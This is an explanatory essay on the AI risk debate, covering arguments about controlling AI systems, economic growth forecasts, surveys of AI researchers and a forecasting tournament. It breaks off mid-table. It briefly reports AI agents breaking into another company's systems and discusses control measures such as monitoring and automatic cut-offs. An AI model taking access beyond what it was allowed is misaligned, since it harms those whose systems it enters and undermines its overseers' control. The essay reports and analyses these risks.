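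Dwarkesh Patel makes a related argument in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the American government, not because he can out-think everyone else. A reader replied that if power comes from cooperation, AI has an advantage, because a system can copy itself and share its memories with the copies.

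The distinction between intelligence and power is a strong point. It shows that intelligence alone isn't enough to take control, which Carlsmith also accepts, but it doesn't show that AI systems will lack the other things they need. Companies already give agents money, computers and passwords because this makes the agents more useful.

So the safety argument depends on whether people can limit what AI systems do with their access. Narayanan and Kapoor list familiar engineering methods for this. Developers can give each system only the access its job requires, monitor it, build in automatic cut-offs, and use simpler, more trusted AI to supervise it. These measures can work even if a system has the wrong goals, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, even though the company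 had strong commercial reasons to keep them under control. The damage was small, as Narayanan and Kapoor might have expected, but the incident makes their claim about control difficult to defend.

### Resilience instead of restriction

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against trying to stop the spread of dangerous AI abilities the way governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls work, to a degree, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep an ability out of reach for longer, a government would have to license models, restrict what researchers publish, and keep adding controls as training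 got cheaper.

They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Against cyberattacks, this includes paying people to report software flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find flaws in their own systems. Against biological attacks, it includes checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker needs equipment and practical skill as well as information. They point to automated tools that find software flaws far faster than people can. These tools have been freely available for years and ended up helping defenders, who had better access to their own systems.

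Narayanan and Kapoor also have this preference because they don't think anyone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. They therefore look for measures that help across many possible futures. If governments restrict AI to stop a superintelligence that never comes, they may concentrate power and leave the public with fewer defences against ordinary misuse.

The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast but not with their view of safety. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the two arguments are separate, and that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can use an AI system the day it comes out, while a hospital may need years to adopt one. Slow adoption could even increase the danger for a while, if attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders do.

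They also admit that resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, and that the US federal government is bad at this. That weakens their case in practice. Even a few months' delay in releasing a dangerous ability could help a hospital that hasn't fixed its software yet. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run.

### How Acemoglu reached less than 1%

The best-known economic estimate on the sceptical side comes from Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025) estimates AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that if AI makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average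 cost saving on those tasks.

He explains his numbers in a column, *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*. Studies of writing tasks and customer service suggested that AI saved 27% of labour costs. Because labour is only part of the cost of a task, the overall saving was 14.4%. For the share of tasks affected, he started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the work in the economy, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for just under a quarter of that within ten years. This gives 4.6%:

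4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. In an early version of the paper, he lowered his estimate to under 0.55% because the studies behind it covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check, and AI may save less on work with no clear measure of success.

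The arithmetic is sound, so critics question the inputs and what the calculation leaves out. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), calls a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, another critic says Acemoglu claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but dismisses the most important ones in a sentence. The main example is faster research. If AI helps scientists invent new products and methods, the benefit goes far beyond lower costs on existing tasks. The critic thinks even a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing power could double productivity growth.

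The inputs are also based on the chatbots of 2023. If agents affect 20% of tasks and cut the cost of those tasks by 40%, the same formula gives a gain of 8% over ten years. That is twelve times Acemoglu's figure, and it assumes neither an intelligence explosion nor faster research.

### What economists forecast in 2025 and 2026

Other economists have used similar methods and reached higher figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates from Aghion and Bunel; Filippucci, Gal and Schief; the Penn Wharton Budget Model; and the OECD.

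| Estimate | What it measures | Extra growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | About 0.07 percentage points |
| Penn Wharton | Productivity and GDP | About 0.15 points up to 2035 |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief | Total factor productivity | 0.25 to 0.6 points |
| OECD | Labour productivity, countries highly exposed to AI | 0.4 to 1.3 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | Total factor productivity | 0.5 to 1.3 points |

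The rows use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable. But even on the highest estimates, AI would add less than 15% to output over ten years.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the US economy. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%. Yet the average economist gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, and even the moderate scenario includes AI that can do almost any freelance programming job that would take a person five days.

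In the rapid scenario, which is close to HLMI, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, about as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists surveyed gave this scenario a 14% chance. If it happens, their median forecast is for growth of 3.5% a year. That would make the economy 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast, but the United States has grown that fast before, most recently over the decade from 1992 to 2001. In this scenario, they also expect the richest 10% of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, and AI to eliminate about 10 million jobs.

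They said they expect no more than this because earlier technologies spread slowly, power plants and data centres take years to build, and the population is ageing. Some added that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%.

But no past economy could manufacture workers, either. Some growth models predict a sharp break from history if AI can replace people at nearly all tasks, including research. In one model by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity grows by more than 18% a year. At that rate, output per worker doubles in about four years, compared with twenty years at 3.5% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if such AI is developed.

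The economists surveyed were very uncertain about growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and much less because they expect different rates of AI progress. A surprising new model would therefore settle only a small part of the disagreement.

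### Hanson's many small steps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008, when he debated Yudkowsky online, that no single AI system is likely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Most innovation, he says, consists of many small improvements by many people. Firms sell their improvements, hire each other's staff and copy what works, so a firm that pulls ahead usually does so only briefly and in one area. A takeover by one system would require a huge improvement that its owners didn't notice and its rivals couldn't match.

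In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), Keller Scholl and Hanson also looked for signs of sudden change in more than 800 types of American job between 1999 and 2019. They found no evidence of a revolution in how much or what kind of work machines did. The data end before ChatGPT, so they show only that earlier predictions of such a revolution were premature.

Hanson thinks change can be gradual without being slow. *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future in which computer copies of human brains do nearly all the work and the economy doubles about every month. He expects growth to be spread across many competitors, which is a different claim from Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that change will take decades.

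The AI industry in 2026 only partly supports Hanson's view. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) sees two or perhaps three companies consolidating control of the best models, far fewer than the many firms Hanson expects. But freely available models are only months behind, which fits Hanson's view that ideas spread.

A lag of a few months is reassuring only at the current pace. If the quality of AI software doubles every 4.5 months, a rival 4.5 months behind has software half as good as the leader's. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the leader's software would be ten doublings ahead, or about a thousand times as good. Hanson would expect the lag to shrink as progress speeds up, because rivals would also have better tools for copying, but it is unclear whether it would shrink enough.

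### Do warnings about extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that talk of extinction is harmful even if the risk is real, because it draws attention away from problems AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions and lost jobs. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) made a version of this argument when the first public warnings appeared. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) repeated it in September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, arguing that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern.

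Concern about distant risks could plausibly draw attention away from present harms, since politicians and journalists have limited time. The British government restricted its AI Safety Summit in 2023 mostly to the risks of the most advanced systems, and more than a hundred organisations and individuals signed a letter complaining that this left out the people AI was already affecting. This one event put distant risks first, but present harms might not have received the attention otherwise.

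The best direct test of whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Most remained more concerned about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. Similarly, few AI researchers name extinction as their main worry.

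The experiments measured opinions just after people read a headline, not how lawmakers divide their time or how foundations divide their money, so crowding out could still happen there. But the remedies often overlap, since secure hospitals and outside checks on AI companies would help with both kinds of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's case doesn't depend on crowding out anyway. A law review on Jotwell notes that their argument against early laws on AGI doesn't extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs and other harms of current AI.

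### What has changed by late 2026

Later evidence counts against two of Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about AI's abilities. In 2025 they wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering "appears to be modest". By May 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). They also thought there were few real tasks at which AI could far surpass people, but the mathematical results that alarmed Christiano in November show that AI can do so in research mathematics.

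They also wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself, but that is no longer a fair description. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, and that AI assistance accounted for 80% of the speed-up. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the most useful evidence from the public version. Even so, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. AI still can't handle the whole process of improving itself, since the agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) did all the engineering but made little progress on the research questions.

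Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities improve quickly. This is reasonable for the parts of their case that concern law, medical trials, construction and public trust, which don't depend on how good the latest model is. In May 2026, American economic growth was still about average and unemployment was below 5%, as they would have predicted.

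Few of these obstacles apply to AI research itself. The companies that develop the models are also the first to use them, and they don't need a licence to do so.

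## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Narayanan, Kapoor, Hinton and Bengio are all computer scientists, yet they disagree about how worried to be. Researchers have polled the wider field about machine intelligence for half a century. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, published in *Nature* the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Hardly any expected a computer to match adult human intelligence within ten years, and the rest were divided among twenty years, fifty years and longer.

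Michie also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. It is unclear how much they disagreed, because Michie offered words instead of numbers, and one person might call a 3% risk negligible while another calls it substantial. Later surveys asked for probabilities.

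### From invited groups to whole conferences

In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people, and 170 replied. The questionnaire defined HLMI more loosely than later surveys did, as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance by 2040. Respondents also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". On average they gave 18% to the worst outcome, which Müller and Bostrom described as an existential catastrophe.

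That average depended heavily on who received the questionnaire. People who had attended a conference on AGI put the probability of the worst outcome at 24% on average, while the most cited authors in AI put it at 8%. Only 29 of those authors replied, so the 8% is a rough figure.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, avoided this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at certain conferences to take its surveys, whatever their interests. The first survey, in 2016, went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, the two main conferences on machine learning. The group repeated most of the questions in 2022 and 2023, and Grace and colleagues report how the answers changed.

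| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

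The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% for seven years. They became less hopeful over that period, as their median for an extremely good outcome fell by half, with most of the drop coming by 2022.

By some measures, concern fell between 2022 and 2023, while ChatGPT came out and the expected date of HLMI moved closer. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. Researchers who expect HLMI sooner therefore don't necessarily expect a worse outcome.

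Surveys outside this series found broadly similar views. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. Zhang and colleagues had changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so the low figure doesn't show that researchers were calmer that year. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only about one in twenty of the people invited took part, and "plausible" is as vague as Michie's "substantial". A 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors found 72% at least somewhat optimistic about where AI will end up and 17% pessimistic.

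### How the 2023 survey worked

The 2023 survey covered authors from six leading venues instead of two, which made it about four times as large as the 2022 survey. Authors from the four new venues held much the same opinions as the rest, so adding them probably didn't cause the changes in results since 2022.

Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of topics to keep the questionnaire short. They also gave different people different versions of the same question, which let them measure how much the wording mattered. They asked nearly everyone to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to estimate how likely its long-run effect on humanity was to be extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad or extremely bad. They gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

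Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave it at least 10%. People on opposite sides of the public debate can cite different numbers from these results, but many respondents held both views.

Consider a researcher who answers like this:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 25% |
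| On balance good | 40% |
| More or less neutral | 15% |
| On balance bad | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 8% |

This researcher thinks a good outcome is more than three times as likely as a bad one (65% against 20%), but also sees about a one in twelve chance of something like extinction. Such answers were common. Among the optimists, 48% (about a third of all respondents) gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Similarly, 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

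Each respondent then answered one of three questions that asked more directly about extinction. Across these and the five-outcome question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, a finding that is often quoted.

| Question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run effect, assuming it exists | 5% | 38% |
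| AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |

The last row looks like a mistake. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022, and its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that this might only be because different people answered the two questions and the true median is close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%.

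The 2023 numbers support that explanation. People tend to answer in round figures, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. 47% did when asked about extinction from any AI cause, and 51% did when asked about loss of control, a difference that could be due to chance. A headline based on the medians could say that researchers think loss of control is twice as likely as extinction from any AI cause, even though the two groups gave nearly the same answers.

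### What respondents expected the machines to be like

Grace and colleagues also asked about the intelligence explosion, which bears on the arguments for catastrophe. They described it as AI doing nearly all research and technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. Asked how likely the argument for this was to be broadly correct, the median respondent answered "even chance". But the median estimate of the chance that worldwide technological progress would speed up dramatically was only 20% within two years of HLMI, and 80% within thirty.

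Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave every trait at least an even chance except "take actions to attain power", which is the trait most important to Carlsmith's argument. Respondents disagreed a lot about that trait, though, and a system that seeks power could be dangerous even if most systems don't.

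Respondents were less hopeful about understanding AI systems. Sixty-one percent said it was unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices. If they are right, developers will have trouble checking what a system is aiming for. This difficulty is also the strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case.

All these answers date from October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and AI agents could do little on their own. The expected date of HLMI had just moved thirteen years in fourteen months, so the same people might give different answers in December 2026.

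### Why the forecast dates are so far apart

The gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour is 69 years in this survey, and it was also large in earlier ones, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues list several possible causes.

One possible explanation for the gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is that only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Someone who fears a large war or a ban on AI research would have had to ignore that fear when answering about HLMI, but not about full automation. This probably doesn't explain most of the 69-year gap, because respondents would have to think such disruption very likely.

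The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before people gave a date for full automation, they had to give dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a difficult job may have led them to give a later date than people who simply imagined "every task".

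Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Their choices of the last jobs to be automated count somewhat against this. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91), the sciences (77) and health care (56). Respondents thinking mainly about the difficulty of manual work would probably have named more plumbers and electricians. Finally, some may have given the date when they expected employers to actually replace everyone, although the question told them to consider only whether it would be possible.

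Even for HLMI alone, the date depends on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would exist within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The 50% point was 17 years away, in 2040, with the first version and 34 years away, in 2057, with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, because Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate.

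In a single month, one group of researchers gave dates ranging from 2040 to 2116 for a 50% chance of nearly the same event, so any single date is a poor guide.

Changes over time are more informative when the wording of the question stays the same. In 2022 the even-odds date for HLMI was 37 years away, and in 2023 it was closer than that under both versions of the question. The date for full automation also moved 48 years earlier. But the expected dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of those tasks were expected within a decade, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the thirteen-year shift in the HLMI date probably reflects a change in general mood as well as new judgements about particular abilities.

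Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents did. This difference has appeared in all three AI Impacts surveys, and nobody has a well-tested explanation for it.

### The worry people name first

A University College London survey appears to contradict the AI Impacts results. In the summer of 2024, it collected answers from 4,260 AI researchers (Tech Brew, 2025) in more than 90 countries (Karanam, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). In response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% gave an answer about existential risk (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

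The UCL question measures which worry researchers put first, while the AI Impacts questions measure how likely they think a disaster is. A researcher might be almost certain that AI will make fraud and false information much worse in the next few years, and also think there is a 5% chance that it eventually causes extinction. That researcher might well name false information if asked for one worry. If everyone in the field thought the same way, the median probability of extinction would be 5%, yet nobody would name it as their main worry. Most homeowners likewise insure against fire, though few would say it is their main worry about their house.

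In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. For two other scenarios, dangerous groups using AI to make weapons such as engineered viruses and rulers using AI to control their populations, the figure was 73%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern. In the same survey, most respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

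The UCL result is good evidence that existential risk does not dominate AI researchers' thinking. It doesn't show that they consider the risk negligible, because respondents could give only one answer, so someone whose second-greatest worry is extinction would be counted the same way as someone who has never thought about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that policymakers should work on the risks the public already worries about instead of speculating about future ones. This doesn't follow from the survey. Researchers may rank false information first because it is an immediate problem, but governments also have to plan for unlikely events that would do far more damage.

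In 2023, 55% of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. This view is also compatible with a 5% estimate, since someone can find stories about hateful robots silly and still think that training machines whose goals we can't check is a serious problem.

Respondents read a summary by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argued that a very capable system will do precisely what people tell it to do, which may differ from what they really want. Of these respondents, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field. Most thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today.

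### Do the questions produce the fear?

Critics have faulted surveys both for exaggerating researchers' concern and for hiding it. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for AI, tried to show that experts weren't worried. He polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, and 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni concluded that for the last two groups, 92.5% of respondents, superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article in *MIT Technology Review* was headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

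Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. Someone who expected it in 2045 and thought it had a 50% chance of killing everyone would have been among the 92.5%. Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and that more than half of their respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome.

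Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's question couldn't support his conclusion, although he had a more distinguished sample than Müller and Bostrom, whose questionnaire went partly to people with a special interest in AGI. The best response to both polls was to ask a broad sample of researchers directly about the danger, as AI Impacts did.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He said many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In particular, respondents could answer some of them only by assuming that human-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such questions could be used to support alarming claims.

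His specific objection applies to only one of the four questions behind the range of 38% to 51%. That question, the one with five outcomes, told people to assume that HLMI will exist. The other three, about extinction, asked about "future AI advances" or advanced AI systems, so a researcher who doubts that HLMI is possible could answer zero. If the assumption had inflated people's fears, the question that contained it should have had the highest share of people giving at least 10%, but it had the lowest.

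His broader complaint is harder to dismiss. A person who has never thought about extinction still has to enter a number when a survey asks for one, and 5% is a natural way to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Few people would think to type 0.01%. Grace and colleagues themselves cite a study by Karger and others that asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways. The answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included example odds of other rare events.

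AI researchers are used to working with numbers, so they may be less easily swayed by example odds. Those who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities, whereas we would expect lower ones if the high figures came from people guessing about an unfamiliar subject. But nobody has settled the question by giving a large sample of AI researchers the same example odds. Until somebody does, it is safer to treat the 5% median as a sign that many researchers take the possibility seriously than as a measurement of how likely it is.

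### Who took part

About 85% of the people invited to the 2023 survey didn't respond, which is normal for such a large survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis in which surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect a response rate of around 10%. The results could still be biased if worried people were more willing to take part.

In the sample, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If researchers who held that view were twice as likely to respond as the others, the share among everyone invited would be about 23%; if they were half as likely, it would be about 55%. Even if none of the people who didn't respond shared the view, more than 1,000 researchers who had recently published at leading venues held it.

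Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias and found little. They paid people to take part and revealed as little as possible about the content in the invitation. Different groups of researchers mostly responded at similar rates. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished, and more than 90% of those who saw any given question answered it. Only 10% said they had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so activists can't have made up much of the sample.

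These checks are reassuring but incomplete, because they can compare respondents with non-respondents on facts such as where they work, but not on their opinions. Dietterich, a sceptic, did not take part because of the questions, and there may have been others like him. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on AI risk, paid for the survey. That is a reason to look closely at the questions, which anyone can do because the full list and the anonymised data are public.

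Bias in who responded is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the 2023 respondents were much less worried than the AI safety specialists at the February 2026 summit.

### Experts and the public

The AAAI ran a survey for a 2025 report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, 475 people took part, of whom 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America. The survey's best-known result is that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

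This result shows that in early 2025 most of these researchers, many of them academics, weren't convinced by the most optimistic claims from industry. It isn't a forecast that AGI is far away, though people often quote it as one. Someone could doubt that larger versions of current systems will be enough and still expect a new idea to lead to AGI within five years. AI companies also do much more than make their models larger, and they change how they train them all the time.

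Also in 2025, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States. It found the experts through AI conference programmes. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. When asked about AI in daily life, 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public.

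The two groups agreed much more about regulation. In both, more than half worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI, and similar shares wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly found that researchers were more positive than the public about the benefits of AI but judged and ranked its risks much as the public did. So experts' greater optimism seems to come more from expecting larger benefits than from thinking the dangers are small.

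The Pew experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more, or because people who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its experts answered in autumn 2024, before most of the events that have alarmed company staff.

### Faster or slower?

Whether researchers think AI is dangerous or feel hopeful about it doesn't necessarily determine how fast they want it to progress. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

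| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%). They were asked to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a careful country or company would not fall behind a reckless one. Even so, only one in twenty wanted much slower progress.

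A year later, the 2024 UCL survey found less enthusiasm for speed. According to Tech Brew, about four in ten researchers opposed developing the technology as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour. The change is smaller than it seems, because someone who wanted somewhat faster progress in 2023 could easily have rejected the more extreme "as fast as possible". In the 2025 AAAI survey, about 70% of respondents opposed a halt to AGI research until there is a way to control such systems fully.

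Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of the researchers surveyed preferred slower progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2023 question covered all of AI, and a researcher could want medical AI to continue at full speed but work on the largest general-purpose models to slow down. "Slowing or stopping" also combines a mild position with a drastic one, so the result doesn't show how many would support a halt. A real change in opinion is still plausible, because the reasons for caution have become much more concrete since 2023.

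*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a petition in which AI company employees call for tools to slow AI development. The signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, warn of a real risk that AI progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want the option of slowing down but don't ask anyone to slow down now, so a person could sign while hoping the tools are never needed. Unlike a survey, the petition records only the people who agree, so it doesn't show what share of staff agree.

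The public is clearer about what it wants. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll of American adults in which 64% said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the speed is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About eight in ten said it is very or extremely important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. Respondents gave protecting workers about the same priority, so a wish for slower progress can come from fear of losing a job as easily as from fear of losing control of AI. One truck driver in Minnesota told the reporters that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night.

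## What superforecasters and standing expert panels predict

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts who took part estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear war, disease and other causes. Unlike survey respondents, who can answer without giving a reason or hearing a counter-argument, they had to explain their estimates in writing, and they could win money for explanations that persuaded other people.

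### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams, superforecasters with other superforecasters and experts with other experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own once more. Participants wrote more than five million words in total.

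All participants estimated the chance of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a selection of 45 shorter-term questions, such as how much companies would spend on training a single AI system. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, some three pages long, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction.

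The experts weren't a random sample of their fields, and only about 30 of them specialised in AI. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quotes the full report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another reader noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take talk of extinction seriously.

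### Scoring a forecast about 2100

Forecasting tournaments normally reward people whose predictions come true. That doesn't work for predictions about the year 2100, and it could never work for extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the reward. For questions about dates after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's answers.

Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She enters that number, then guesses that the median expert will say 4% and the median superforecaster 0.5%. When the tournament ends, the organisers score her two guesses against the real medians of 3% and 0.38%, and she does well because both are close. Her own 1% doesn't affect the score, so she has no reason to move it towards what other people think.

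Reciprocal scoring assumes that someone who understands the evidence well will also be good at predicting what other informed people conclude from it. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people who do well at it also make good short-range forecasts. Nobody knows whether this holds over decades. If all the participants made the same mistake, the scoring wouldn't reveal it, because they would still predict each other's answers correctly.

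### What the forecasters thought in 2022

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its results record what people believed before the recent surge in AI. These were the median forecasts:

| AI causes | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A global catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
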